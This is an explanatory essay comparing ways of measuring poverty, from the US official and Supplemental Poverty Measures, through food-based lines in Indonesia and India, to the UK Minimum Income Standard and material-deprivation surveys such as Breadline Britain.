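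Freezing the line makes comparisons over time straightforward. The fall in the poverty rate from 19.5% in 1963 to under 11% today means that a smaller share of people have less than a fixed amount of purchasing power. But people's idea of a minimum tends to rise with incomes. Fisher cites evidence from several countries that when incomes have grown, researchers who draw up a new absolute line set it higher in real terms than the last one. In a Gallup poll reported in 1990, Americans on average put the poverty line 24% above the official figure.

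The official measure also compares Orshansky's thresholds, which referred to income after tax, with cash income before tax, because the only good national survey recorded income that way. She knew this and thought it would understate poverty. The mismatch later began to overstate poverty for many families, as the government gave more of its help through tax credits, food assistance and rent subsidies, none of which counts as pre-tax cash.

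### The Supplemental Poverty Measure

Since 2011 the Census Bureau has published the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) alongside the official measure. The bureau's report *Poverty in the United States* summarises the differences. For the SPM, its statisticians count benefits such as food assistance as income and subtract taxes, work expenses and medical expenses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates separate thresholds for the SPM from what families have recently spent on food, clothing, shelter, utilities, telephone and internet, and adjusts them for local housing costs and for whether a family rents, has a mortgage or owns its home outright.

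The threshold starts from a percentage of median spending on these items, currently 82%, so a family at the threshold can afford somewhat less of the basics than the median family. The percentage is a convention. The bureau recently lowered it from 83% while correcting errors in its computer code, as *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) explains. The correction changed the poverty rates by at most 0.3 percentage points.

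The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Research Supplemental Poverty Measure Thresholds* (2026) gives 2025 thresholds of $41,701 for two adults and two children who rent, $41,323 for those with a mortgage and $34,326 for those who own their home outright. All three are above the official threshold of $32,649.

The latest Census figures, from September 2026, put 10.2% of Americans below the official line in 2025, down from 10.7% in 2024. WBOI's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026) gives the number as 34.5 million. The SPM rate was 13.1%, statistically unchanged from 13.0%. Both rates probably understate poverty somewhat, because people with low incomes are less likely to answer the survey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in 2024*.

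The official poverty measure and the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) diverged in 2025 largely because the SPM thresholds rose by 4.4 to 6.3%, while the official line rose by 2.6%. The SPM thresholds are based on five years of spending, with a lag of one year, so the 2025 thresholds reflected growth in real spending from 2019 to 2024. In the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* (2026), Arloc Sherman and Danilo Trisi report that the SPM rate would have dropped to 12.6% if the thresholds had risen only with prices that year. They suspect that households' higher spending during the pandemic may have pushed up the SPM thresholds, and conclude that poorer families' circumstances probably improved.

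The Census Bureau is studying a compromise. *Simplifying SPM Poverty Thresholds* (2026), a bureau working paper, tests thresholds that are updated for living standards every ten years and only for prices in between, much as officials proposed for the official line in 1973. With this method, the poverty rate for 2024 is 11.3% instead of 12.9%, and the fall in poverty since the Great Recession is 26% instead of 14%. The timing of an update can therefore account for nearly half of the apparent progress.

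### The $140,000 poverty line

In November 2025 Michael Green, a portfolio manager, published *The Valley of Death*, an essay that spread quickly online and into the national press. He described reading that the poverty line was three times the cost of a minimum diet in 1963, adjusted for inflation, and concluding that the number was "a lie". Noahpinion's *The "$140,000 poverty line" is very silly* quotes the central step in his argument, which is that families now spend a far smaller share of their money on food than in 1955, so keeping Orshansky's logic and updating the share means multiplying the food cost by 16 instead of three. That would put the line for a family of four close to $140,000.

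Green used the official line of $31,200, which implies a food budget of $10,400. The table below applies different food shares to that budget. Most of the shares come from *How Not to Redefine Poverty* (2025), a rebuttal by Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

| Food as a share of spending | Multiplier | Line for a family of four |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5% (1901) | 2.4 | $24,470 |
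| One-third (Orshansky's figure, from 1955) | 3 | $31,200 |
| 12.9% (all food, 2023) | 7.8 | $80,620 |
| 7.8% (food eaten at home, 2023) | 12.8 | $133,300 |
| 6.25% (Green's multiplier) | 16 | $166,400 |

Green's own multiplier gives a poverty line more than $26,000 above his headline figure. A larger error is that he counted only groceries, whereas Orshansky's one-third share for food included meals out. Counting all food lowers the line to about $80,000.

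Winship mainly objects that the recalculation makes no sense even when done correctly. The food share has fallen mainly because Americans are richer. In 2023 dollars, the average household spent about $10,000 on food in both 1960 and 2023, while the median family's income rose by nearly $55,000. Suppose the average family has an income of 300 a week and spends 100 of it on food, and the minimum diet costs 40. The poverty line is three times the cost of the diet, or 120. A generation later prices are the same, but the average family has 600 and spends 120 on food. The multiplier is now five and the line is 200, so a family that has lived on 150 throughout is now counted as poor, though it can buy as much as before.

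This seems right to me as arithmetic about any refreshed multiplier, including the one that the officials of 1973 wanted.

The Department of Agriculture's cheapest food plan now costs a family of four about $12,000 a year. With food at 12.9% of spending, the 1973 method would give a line of roughly $93,000, not far below the median family income of $105,800. But the objection that average budgets include comforts also applies to Orshansky's multiplier of three. Winship cites a federal study in which about 36% of American spending in 1960 went on things other than necessities. The government kept those comforts in the line without adding more.

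Green's second argument was a budget for two working parents with two children. Childcare, housing, food, transport, healthcare, other essentials and tax came to $136,500, which he presented as a conservative national figure. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl replied in Economist Writing Every Day's *The Poverty Line is Not $140,000* (2025) that Green had treated average spending as the minimum. The budget included about $14,700 for food, roughly what a family of four actually spends, including at restaurants. Green then conceded that his costs came from Essex County, New Jersey, an expensive area, and suggested Lynchburg, Virginia, as more typical. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Poverty Lines Are Hard to Define* (2025), Horpedahl used the same calculator as Green and found that the family would need $93,755 in Lynchburg. Childcare for two was $12,544 there, compared with about $33,000 in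 Green's budget.

That is still nearly three times the official line, partly because the two figures have different purposes. Fortune (2025) quotes Green's definition of the real poverty line as the point where a family can afford the essentials "without relying on means-tested benefits". A family that manages on $45,000 with food assistance and public health insurance has its needs more or less met, but is poor by that definition. It is useful to know how much income a family needs to pay its own way, and the charity United Way already estimates something similar. By its estimate, 42% of American households fall short, as do 20% of married couples with children and 75% of single mothers. Calling all of them poor would blur the difference between families who lack essentials and families who need help to afford them.

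Green's complaint about the benefits themselves is better supported. Horpedahl modelled a Lynchburg couple with two small children and found that their resources hardly rose as their earnings went from about $45,000 to $62,000, because benefits shrank almost as fast as pay grew. At $63,000, where food assistance stopped, they were no better off than at $40,000. A higher poverty line would not solve this, since benefits would still have to taper off at some income.

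### Reading the line off a calorie norm

Governments in poorer countries have mostly used one of two other methods. Under the food-energy intake method, statisticians choose a calorie norm, say 2,100 a day, and use a household survey to plot how many calories people eat at each level of total spending. The poverty line is the spending level at which people typically reach the norm. The method needs no food basket or price data, and it needs no separate allowance for rent or clothing because total spending already includes them.

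The weakness of the food-energy intake method is that people do not buy calories as cheaply as they can. As they become better off, they switch from cassava to rice and from rice to meat, so their calories rise much more slowly than their spending. Suppose villagers typically reach 2,100 calories a day when they spend 2.50 a day, while townspeople, who eat more meat and do less physical work, reach it at 4.00. These amounts become the two poverty lines. If prices are 10% higher in the town, what a villager buys for 2.50 costs 2.75 there. A townsperson who spends 3.50 could buy all of it and have 0.75 left, but counts as poor, while the villager does not.

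*How Robust Is a Poverty Profile?* (1994), by Martin Ravallion and Benu Bidani of the World Bank, compared the two methods on Indonesian survey data from 1990. On food-energy lines, poverty was more common in the towns than in the countryside. On lines that priced the same standard of living in each place, poverty was more common in the countryside, and the ranking of regions changed as well. Indonesia's official lines at the time also put the poverty rate higher in towns, at 16.8% compared with 14.3% in the countryside. The official urban line, 20,614 rupiah a month, was 55% above the rural one. Distributing government money according to those rates would have favoured the towns.

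### Pricing a basket and adding an allowance

Ravallion and Bidani instead used the cost-of-basic-needs method. Statisticians choose a basket of foods that meets the calorie norm and price it in each region. They then add an allowance for other necessities based on the spending of people close to the poverty line, whereas Orshansky used the spending of the average family.

There are two common ways to set the allowance. Suppose the basket costs 2.00 a day and, in the survey, people whose total spending is 2.00 spend 1.40 of it on food. They could buy the whole basket but give up some of it to pay for other things, so it is reasonable to treat those things as necessities too. The allowance is the 0.60 they spend on them, and the lower line is 2.60.

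The upper line starts from people who actually spend 2.00 on food. If their total spending is 3.20, the allowance is 1.20 and the line is 3.20. Writing F for the cost of the basket and f(x) for the food spending of people whose total spending is x:

lower line = F + (F − f(F)) = 2.00 + (2.00 − 1.40) = 2.60

upper line = the value of x at which f(x) = F, which here is 3.20

Many people may live between the two lines, and the method gives no firm reason to prefer either. The argument for the lower line, based on what people sacrifice, is appealing, but someone on 2.60 will usually spend less than 2.00 on food. People at the upper line do spend enough to buy the basket, but their other spending may include a few things they could do without. For comparison, if the average household in this country spent 40% of its budget on food, Orshansky's method would put the line at 5.00.

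The food basket reflects eating habits as well as calorie needs. A diet of the cheapest available grains and beans would meet the calorie norm at very low cost, but hardly anyone would eat it, so statisticians usually copy the diet of a poorer group and scale it up to the norm. The cost of the basket depends on which group they copy. If the poorest fifth pay 0.80 per thousand calories and the next fifth pay 1.00, a basket of 2,100 calories costs 1.68 or 2.10. Statisticians have to choose the group before they know who is poor. Some deal with this by calculating a line, taking the people near it as the new reference group, and repeating until the line settles.

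### India's argument over calories

India has tried most of these approaches. In 1979 a task force of the Planning Commission, which ran the country's five-year plans, adopted norms of 2,400 calories a day in rural areas and 2,100 in towns. It used a 1973–74 survey to find the monthly spending at which people typically reached those norms, which was 49.09 rupees per person in rural areas and 56.64 in towns. The commission later updated these food-energy lines only for price changes, as the American government had done with Orshansky's line.

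Over the following decades rural Indians spent more in real terms but ate fewer calories. By 2004–05 people at the rural poverty line were eating well under the 2,400 calories a day on which the line was based. The economist Utsa Patnaik counted everyone in the countryside who ate less than 2,400 calories as poor and got a poverty rate of 87%, compared with the official rate of 28%.

In *Food and Nutrition in India* (2009), Angus Deaton and the development economist Jean Drèze found that rural calorie intake had fallen by about a tenth since 1983. It had fallen even among people at the same level of real spending, so poverty could not be the main cause. They tentatively suggested that people needed fewer calories because they did less heavy labour and had fewer infections. That undermines Patnaik's figure, since 2,400 calories may no longer have been the right norm. It does not show that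 Indians were eating enough, and Deaton and Drèze stressed that India's rates of undernutrition were among the highest in the world.

In 2009 an expert group under the economist Suresh Tendulkar stopped using calorie norms as the basis of India's poverty line. It took the living standard at the existing urban line and worked out what the same standard would cost in villages. This raised the estimated rural poverty rate for 2004–05 from 28.3% to 41.8%. The group checked that people near the new line had roughly adequate diets, but the urban line it started from was based on what townspeople spent in the 1970s.

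Many Indians first learned how low the line was in 2011, when the Planning Commission told the Supreme Court that it came to about 32 rupees a day in towns and 26 in villages. After the outcry, the government appointed another group, under the economist C. Rangarajan, which reported in 2014. The group restored calorie norms, at 2,155 in villages and 2,090 in towns, and added requirements for protein and fat. It based the amounts for rent, clothing, schooling and transport on what households in the middle of the distribution spent, a method closer to the American SPM than to the cost-of-basic-needs lines described above. Its line gave a poverty rate of 29.5% for 2011–12, compared with 21.9% on the Tendulkar line, a difference of more than 90 million people. The government never adopted the group's line. Moatsos notes that 21.9% is still the latest figure for India's national line in the World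 Bank's database.

### A comparable budget for Europe

National food-based poverty lines are hard to compare because each statistical office makes its own choices. According to Moatsos, these include the nutrient targets, the group whose spending serves as a model, the price index and the adjustment for different households. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tried to make the same choices for every EU country in its project on measuring and monitoring absolute poverty (ABSPO). Its researchers price a common minimum standard at national costs, so the lines differ between countries even after conversion at PPPs.

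The average poverty rate on these lines, about 15%, is close to the EU's relative rate, but the two rates measure different things and could easily differ widely within particular countries. Moatsos used these budgets in his experiment with a single European line, and the size of the errors suggests how much the cost of the same standard varies.

Comparable budgets also have to cover needs other than food, and Orshansky thought there were no accepted standards for those. A survey can show how much heating Finnish households buy, but someone still has to judge how much they need. In ABSPO, researchers make that judgement, whereas in the United Kingdom a long-running project has asked groups of ordinary people to make it.

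## The United Kingdom's Minimum Income Standard

The UK's Minimum Income Standard (MIS) is based on household budgets drawn up by groups of ordinary people. They discuss each item, from the sofa to the toothpaste, until they agree on the least a household needs to live decently. Researchers at Loughborough University have run the project since 2008, with funding from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, which grew out of a trust founded by Seebohm Rowntree's father. Unlike the statisticians behind most food-based poverty lines, the groups have to justify the non-food items.

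### How a group builds a budget

The project began with eight groups, which discussed in general terms between 2006 and 2008 what a minimum should cover. The researchers condensed these discussions into a short definition that every later group has worked from. According to the definition, as quoted in the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026), a minimum standard of living "includes, but is more than just, food, clothes and shelter" and also means having what one needs for "the opportunities and choices necessary to participate in society".

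The researchers recruit each group from one type of household, with a mix of incomes and backgrounds, so that parents discuss what parents need and pensioners what pensioners need. They ask people to think about an imagined person instead of themselves, such as Charlie, the lone parent in the 2026 groups. They don't tell the group what Charlie earns, because people might then list what Charlie can afford instead of what Charlie needs. The group imagines walking through Charlie's home room by room, then considers life outside it, and agrees on the quantity, quality, retailer and lifespan of each item. The researchers price the list and spread the cost of durable goods over their lifetimes, so a £520 sofa that lasts ten years would add £1 a week.

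Experts help with the food and fuel budgets. A nutritionist turns the group's typical meals into a week's menu, compares it with healthy-eating guidelines and suggests any changes to later groups, which decide whether to accept them. A domestic energy specialist calculates how much fuel it takes to keep the home warm.

New groups in other towns then go through the list. *The minimum income standard as a benchmark of a 'participatory social minimum'*, by project researchers Davis, Hirsch and Padley, describes how this settles disagreements. Some parents thought a tumble dryer was a luxury and others thought a family couldn't manage without one. They agreed that a family needs one once it has three or more children. Another group split over whether secondary school children should be able to go on school trips abroad. The researchers put both arguments to a later group, which chose to include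 trips related to the curriculum and end-of-year outings within the UK, reasoning that parents who wanted the foreign trip could pay for it out of the family's holiday money.

Every four years, new groups draw up the lists from scratch, which the researchers call a rebase. The most recent was in 2024. Two years after each rebase, other groups review the lists. They change an item only if they give a clear reason and reach a consensus, meaning general agreement rather than unanimity. In the other years, the researchers only update the prices.

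### Where the method came from

William Beveridge used household budgets in 1942 to justify the benefit rates he proposed for the post-war welfare state. *Minimum income standards*, an article on how the UK might set such budgets, reports that later governments largely neglected them and that New Labour rejected them when it reviewed its measures of child poverty. Academics continued to develop them, and the Family Budget Unit at the University of York priced a "low cost but acceptable" budget at about the poverty line and a "modest but adequate" one at roughly twice that. The unit relied more on experts than the Minimum Income Standard does.

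In 1987 the social policy researcher Robert Walker proposed letting the public decide what counts as enough. Researchers were already using surveys to ask people which items they considered necessities, but Walker objected that this demanded instant answers to questions most respondents had hardly thought about. He feared that they would repeat what they imagined the experts wanted to hear. He argued that people reach an informed consensus by talking to each other, which a questionnaire doesn't let them do.

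Sue Middleton developed the proposal and decided who should take part in the discussions. Studies in New Zealand, Canada and Belgium had recruited only people on low incomes because they were thought to know best what a modest living required. Middleton thought such groups would describe life on a low income rather than what anyone in the country should have. MIS follows her approach. For the first standard, in 2008, the researchers held 39 group discussions and day-long workshops with people from all income backgrounds, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A minimum income standard for Britain*. More than 160 groups have now taken part.

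### The 2026 review and the end of social housing

Thirteen groups of seven to nine people reviewed the 2024 lists between October 2025 and February 2026, in cities from Norwich to Edinburgh. They left most of the lists alone and changed nothing in clothing, but they made one very large change to housing. Since 2008, groups had assumed that families and pensioners could rent from a council or housing association, at a regulated rent well below the market rate. Groups had dropped this assumption for working-age adults without children in 2014, and in 2026 they dropped it for families and pensioners too.

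Participants still thought social housing was good enough, but they didn't believe a household could get it within a reasonable time. A father in Cardiff with a disabled son described an estimated wait of at least eight years. In England outside London, the expected wait for a home with three or more bedrooms ranges from 0.7 years in Tonbridge and Malling to 75.5 years in Mansfield. No participant was enthusiastic about private renting. They complained of mould, repairs that took nearly two years and landlords who might sell up.

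The new assumption raised the required income of a lone parent with two children, one of pre-school age and one at primary school, to £67,600 a year before tax. In social housing the same parent would need £59,800. The 2025 figure was £60,800, so without the change of tenure the requirement would have fallen by £1,000, mainly because the state now pays for more childcare.

The extra rent is much smaller than £7,800. The family pays £184 a week in private rent, and the researchers' percentages imply that a social rent would have been about £129, a difference of less than £3,000 a year. The parent has to earn far more than that to cover it because taxes rise and benefits fall as earnings grow.

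The budgets suggest that what the public expects barely changed, and that the jump came mostly from families losing access to the cheapest way of meeting the standard. The family still has a three-bedroom house, but in some ways it is a worse one, since the tenancy is less secure and the researchers assume solid walls, which make it more expensive to heat. Without rent and childcare, the lone parent's weekly budget rose by 2.1%, less than the 2.8% rate of inflation.

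This makes the new figure a poor guide for people who already have a social tenancy. A parent with one still needs about £59,800. Some of the parents in Leeds similarly pointed out that a family already in social housing could move to a bigger home more easily than a newcomer could get in. The mismatch is probably greatest among pensioners, more of whom rent from social landlords than from private ones.

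Changes in what the state provides can also lower the budgets. When bus travel became free for pensioners in 2008, the pensioner budget no longer included fares, which had made up nearly 10% of what a single pensioner needed, excluding rent and council tax. Davis and colleagues point out that a relative income line did not reflect this change.

### Streaming, braids and physiotherapy

The 2026 groups also kept an allowance of £200 a year for each working-age adult, first added in 2024, and extended it to pensioners. It pays for a few sessions of something like physiotherapy or counselling while a person waits for treatment on the National Health Service (NHS). One argument against including pensioners was that they don't usually need to get fit for work. The pensioners thought that their health and quality of life mattered anyway, and a man in Nottingham said that a bad back needs treating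 at any age. As with housing, the need was an old one, but people had lost confidence that a public service would meet it in time. Some NHS waiting lists have begun to shorten since 2023, but the groups relied on their own experience of trying to get an appointment.

The argument about television was more about what counts as a need. Every household's budget already had a smart TV and a television licence, and families and pensioners also had a streaming subscription. The 2026 groups added one for working-age adults without children, at £5.99 a month for Netflix with adverts. Some participants said they could manage with what was free. Others replied that people talk about these programmes, and a woman in Norwich who had only Disney+ said she had felt left out because she hadn't seen *Stranger Things*. Someone also noted that £6 buys about one pint of beer. These are decent arguments for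 a subscription because the definition of the minimum includes taking part in society, not only food, clothes and shelter. Even so, a subscription is the sort of item that makes outsiders suspicious of the standard as a whole.

In Bristol, a man asked whether hair braiding, which he mentioned along with extensions, was a luxury. A woman whose children are of mixed heritage answered that they didn't need extensions but did need their hair braided. The groups kept a budget for a monthly hairdresser's visit large enough to cover braiding. A survey would have counted the man's and the woman's opinions equally, but in the group he heard from someone who knew more about it than he did, which is much of the reason for having people deliberate.

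### What households need, and what they get

The table gives the incomes needed in 2026, before tax. The last two columns show the share of the standard a household reaches, first on out-of-work benefits or a pension, then with every adult working full time on the National Living Wage, the legal minimum of £12.71 an hour. Each share is the household's income after housing and childcare costs, divided by the budget for everything else, and assumes that people claim everything they are entitled to.

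| Household | Income needed, renting privately | Income needed, social housing | Share of MIS on benefits or pension | Share of MIS in full-time work on the National Living Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | £31,500 | – | about 25% | 73% |
| Couple, no children | £44,800 | – | about 25% | 112% |
| Lone parent, two children | £67,600 | £59,800 | 36% | 67% |
| Couple, two children | £77,400 | £73,600 | 28% | 80% |
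| Single pensioner | £21,300 | £15,900 | 90% | – |
| Pensioner couple | £33,400 | £30,600 | 83–87% | – |

A lone parent who works half-time reaches 59% of the standard. Working full-time raises this to only 67%, because childcare costs more and benefits are withdrawn as pay rises. A lone parent on out-of-work benefits reaches 36%, down from 43% in 2025, but would have reached 44% in social housing. Loughborough University's *Difficulty accessing socially rented homes means some families need close to £8,000* partly attributes the shortfall to the limit on help with private rents, which the government has frozen since 2024.

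The budgets are for living indefinitely, including the cost of replacing things as they wear out, while benefits may only have to last a few months. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because household goods and clothing together make up a tenth of the single adult's budget after housing costs, and benefits fall short by about three-quarters.

The budgets are also used in calculating the real Living Wage, a voluntary rate for employers who want accreditation, separate from the legal minimum. The Living Wage Commission endorsed using MIS in 2016 because the standard rests on social consensus. Turning the budgets into one hourly rate requires a further judgement, because any single rate will be more than some households need and far less than others need. At 37.5 hours a week, the incomes in the table work out at about £11.50 an hour for each member of a childless couple, £16 for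 a single adult, £20 for each parent in a couple and nearly £35 for a lone parent.

Researchers have tried the method in countries including France, Japan, Singapore, Mexico and South Africa, each with its own definition of the minimum. Ireland has a continuing programme, whose budgets are called the Minimum Essential Standard of Living. *Minimum essential budgets* (2012), a comment by the Irish think tank TASC, notes that the Irish researchers typically priced groceries at the cheapest supermarket own-brand lines. The British groups also choose own-brand food but avoid the very cheapest ranges, to leave people some choice. TASC complained that the Irish publication gave only totals, when item-by-item prices would have helped money advisers and the government department that sets benefits. It valued the weekly layout, which shows how easily a medical bill or a funeral can upset a small budget.

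### Would other groups have decided the same?

Roughly a hundred people took part in the 2026 review, so the budgets may depend partly on who they were. Davis and colleagues accept that MIS can't be repeated within a known margin of error, as a large survey can. They rely on later groups to check earlier ones, and on comparing the budgets when groups start again. The single person's budget that groups drew up from scratch in 2014 was 2.5% lower in real terms than the one from 2008. Between 2008 and 2016, the budgets for most families with children changed by between −4% and +3%, but the budget for a lone parent with a baby rose by 12%, largely because parents had decided in 2012 that a family needed a car.

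Some changes had no such reason. Parents listed six glass tumblers in 2012 and two sets of four in 2016. The researchers also began asking groups to list toiletries one by one instead of guessing a total, which seems to have raised the budget for personal goods. Davis and colleagues therefore advise readers not to give small changes much weight.

The 2.5% figure is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on who took part. It is weaker evidence that the public would reach the same budget unaided, because both sets of groups used the same definition, took the same imaginary tour of the house and were part of the same research programme. Agreement between a review and the previous list is weaker evidence still, since items stay unless a group agrees to change them. A more demanding test would be for a second team to run its own rebase in the same year and compare the totals.

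Facilitators could also steer a discussion or let the loudest people decide. Davis and colleagues say they can't eliminate these risks. Two researchers analyse each group's decisions using transcripts, and they write the decisions on a flipchart during the session so that people can object. In the published transcripts, researchers occasionally nudge participants. During a discussion of health appointments among parents in Sheffield, the researcher asked, "So it's certainly not become easier in the past two years?" A man replied that everything was becoming harder. The question wasn't neutral, but he would probably have said so anyway, since another parent had just described a massive waiting list.

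### Generosity without a bill

The groups never have to give up one item to afford another, and they don't have to pay the taxes that would bring everybody up to the standard. A single adult's budget includes a meal out every month, two takeaways a month, three paid leisure activities a week and an annual holiday in Britain. Social and cultural participation comes to £63.67 a week, compared with £79.71 for food. Each item seems modest, and a group could easily agree to all of them and then be surprised by the total.

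The researchers reply that participants constantly separate what people need from what would be nice to have. Participants have rejected leather sofas, cars for city households without children, and foreign school trips. In 2014, after several hard years, they cut the allowance for eating out. According to Poverty and Social Exclusion's *Minimum budget standards*, groups have to leave out anything "aspirational", and the researchers compare the resulting budgets with what households actually spend.

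These refusals show that the groups aren't simply writing wish lists, but not what the same people would choose if they had to keep to a fixed sum. The definition also gives an advantage to whoever wants to add something, because it mentions choices and participation from the start. But a fixed sum would change the question, since people asked what Charlie needs can reasonably ignore who will pay. If a government asked the same people how much taxpayers should give Charlie, they might well name a lower figure, and the government couldn't work out from the MIS budgets how much lower it would be.

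### A standard that over a third of people miss

In 2023/24, 25.3 million people lived in households below the standard, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Households living below a Minimum Income Standard*. That was 37.5% of the population, up from 27.2% in 2008/09 and the highest share since the series began. The share was 52.6% among children and 22.9% among pensioners. In just over half of the working-age households below the standard, every adult was in work. The official relative poverty rate did not rise in the same way, which the report attributes to that measure being less sensitive to rising costs.

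The switch to private renting should have little direct effect on future counts, because the researchers compare each household's income after its actual housing and childcare costs with a budget that excludes those costs. A family in a council house will not fall below the standard just because the hypothetical family is now assumed to rent privately.

The researchers don't describe the 37.5% of people in the UK who are below the Minimum Income Standard (MIS) as poor. They point out that nobody asked the groups to define poverty, and Davis and colleagues describe the standard as a "beacon of decent living standards", a direction to move in. Almost everyone below the official line of 60% of median income is also below MIS, but many people below MIS are above that line.

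The Joseph Rowntree Foundation sometimes claims more than the method supports. It describes the 7.7 million children below the standard as "unable to fully participate in society", but that number must include children whose parents are a few pounds a week short. The standard can be too low for some people. It assumes reasonably good health and a home in a town or city outside London, so someone with a disability could have more than the minimum and still not have enough.

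To identify people in more serious difficulty, the researchers also count those below 75% of the standard (15.6 million people, or 23.1%) and those below half of it (11.4%). Earlier work found that people below the 75% mark were much more likely to go without basic things, but Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence generally shows these risks rising gradually as income falls, with no clear jump. The groups gave reasons for every item in the full budget, but nobody has given comparable reasons for setting a mark at 75% of it, so that mark is a convention, much like the EU's 60% of the median. Income below any of these marks is also only indirect evidence that people are going without.

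## Surveys of what people think nobody should go without

The Minimum Income Standard (MIS) shows how many people have too little money for a decent life, but not what they go without. To find that out, other researchers take a list of goods and activities that most people regard as necessary and ask survey respondents which ones they have. Anyone who cannot afford several of them counts as materially deprived. Unlike an MIS budget, the list doesn't have to be complete, because someone who cannot afford to heat their home, for example, is probably short of other things too.

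### Townsend's twelve items

The method goes back to Peter Townsend, a British sociologist who surveyed living standards across the United Kingdom in 1968–69 and published the results in *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979). He argued that people are poor when they have so much less than the average that they cannot take part in the ordinary life of their society. Sen disputed how far this made poverty relative, but the criticism more relevant to these surveys was of Townsend's evidence.

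Townsend recorded 60 indicators of people's "style of living", from diet and fuel to conditions at work, and chose 12 of them for a summary index (McKnight, Bucelli and colleagues, 2024, *Review of the UK Material Deprivation Measures*). People scored a point for each item they lacked. The items included a week's holiday in the past year, having a friend round for a meal or snack in the past month, a refrigerator, a cooked breakfast most days, fresh meat at least four days a week and a Sunday joint.

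Townsend then compared the scores with people's incomes. If deprivation rose steadily as income fell, any poverty line would be the researcher's choice. He suggested that it rose much faster below a certain income, as if households at that point began to withdraw from ordinary life. This would give income the kind of natural threshold that Casal thinks it lacks. The results were mixed, but he found some evidence of such a threshold for different types of household, always above the benefit rates of the time.

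In 1981 the economist David Piachaud objected that the index counted matters of taste as signs of poverty. A well-paid vegetarian who skipped breakfast would have scored three points out of 12. Many people on low incomes lacked few of the items, while some people far above Townsend's line lacked several. Piachaud thought ways of living varied too much at every income for there to be a sharp break between the poor and everyone else. Townsend had also picked the 12 items himself without explaining his choice, although he called the index illustrative.

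### Breadline Britain

Two years later, the producer Joanna Mack and the researcher Stewart Lansley offered an answer to Piachaud in the television series *Breadline Britain*. For the series, they commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI. Unlike in Townsend's survey, the public decided which items were necessities, and a person counted as deprived of an item only if they said they could not afford it. Mack and Lansley called this an enforced lack.

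The survey gave a representative sample of adults a list of 35 items and asked which ones everybody should be able to afford and nobody should have to do without. It classed an item as a necessity if at least half the respondents chose it, and 26 items qualified. To record what people had, interviewers asked them to sort a card for each item into one of four boxes: have and couldn't do without, have and could do without, don't have but don't want, and don't have and can't afford. Only cards in the last box counted towards deprivation, so a vegetarian's not wanting a Sunday joint no longer counted as deprivation.

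*Breadline Britain 1983*, an online account of the survey, reports that 64.1% of respondents supported the average item. The table shows some of the items that passed and failed.

| Item | Called it a necessity | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Heating for the living areas of the home | 97% | Yes |
| Three meals a day for children | 82% | Yes |
| Refrigerator | 77% | Yes |
| Roast joint once a week | 67% | Yes |
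| One week's holiday away from home | 63% | Yes |
| Television | 51% | Yes |
| Best outfit for special occasions | 48% | No |
| Telephone | 43% | No |
| Night out once a fortnight | 36% | No |
| Car | 22% | No |
| Packet of cigarettes every other day | 14% | No |

Few of these items are needed for survival. Most respondents evidently thought that a minimum should include some comfort and enjoyment, as the MIS groups did later. In *Poor Britain*, Mack and Lansley (1985) estimated that at least 5.5 million people could not afford basic foods such as two hot meals a day or meat or fish every other day. Nearly half a million children did not have three meals a day because their parents lacked money.

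Researchers repeated the survey in 1990, 1999 and 2012, changing the list each time. The 2012 Poverty and Social Exclusion survey tested 46 items for adults and 30 for children. Most respondents considered 25 of the adult items and 24 of the children's items necessities. By then a majority counted a telephone as a necessity, but no longer a weekly roast or a week's holiday. The final index also covered visits to the dentist, although Mack and Lansley had left out health care because the state mostly paid for it.

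Between 1983 and 2012, the share of people who could not afford three or more necessities rose from 14% to 30%. These figures are not directly comparable, because later lists added items that many people cannot afford, such as regular savings and home contents insurance. When the count is limited to items that respondents voted on in 1983, 1999 and 2012, along with newly invented goods, the poverty rate fell by more than half.

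The two trends measure different things. If the public now thinks everyone should be able to save, a measure of what people consider necessary should include savings. But if savings were just as important in 1983 and nobody asked about them, the earlier figure was too low and some of the rise is not real. The surveys cannot show which is true, because respondents could judge only the items the researchers had listed.

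### How many missing items make someone poor?

If every item on the list is a necessity, lacking just one could count as poverty. Mack and Lansley thought that would be too broad. They wanted to count only people whose enforced lack of necessities affected their way of living, so they set the threshold at three items.

David Gordon, a social scientist at the University of Bristol who worked on the later surveys, looked for a threshold in the data instead. His method tries each possible cut-off and picks the one that makes households most alike within each group and most different between the two groups. Suppose six households have weekly incomes of £500, £460, £420, £240, £210 and £150, and lack 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 items respectively. If households lacking two or more items count as poor, the better-off group averages £460 and the poor group £200, and no household is more than £50 from its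 group's average. With a cut-off of one item, the household on £420 joins the poor group and is £165 above its average. With a cut-off of three, the household on £240 joins the better-off group and is £165 below its average. Two is therefore the best cut-off. The method can also test income cut-offs, to find the best combination of income and number of missing items.

This is less arbitrary than picking a number, but it doesn't establish that Townsend's threshold exists. Some cut-off will always separate the groups best, even if there is no real gap between them. If the six incomes were £500, £430, £360, £290, £220 and £150, with households lacking 0 to 5 items in that order, the method would put the first three in one group and the last three in the other, although income and the number of items lacked change by the same amount at every step. The method also uses income to check a measure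 that researchers developed because they distrusted income. McKnight and colleagues recommend a broader measure of living standards that could include savings, debts and food security, and accept that some judgement will still be needed.

The number of people counted as deprived depends heavily on the threshold. Using a Canadian list of 17 items, Notten and Kaplan found that 18.6% of people were deprived if the threshold was two missing items, 12.9% if it was three and 9.1% if it was four.

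A single cut-off also hides differences between people on the same side of it. *Beyond the Poverty Line*, a research summary from the *International Journal of Population Data Science*, describes an analysis of more than 5,000 British families with children. The families fell into five groups with different patterns of deprivation, while the official measure divided them into only two.

### The official measures

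The European Union measures deprivation with a list of 13 items, seven about the household and six about the individual. They include clothes, food, a car, an internet connection and some money to spend on oneself. Eurostat counts a person as materially and socially deprived if they cannot afford at least five of the items, and as severely deprived if they cannot afford at least seven.

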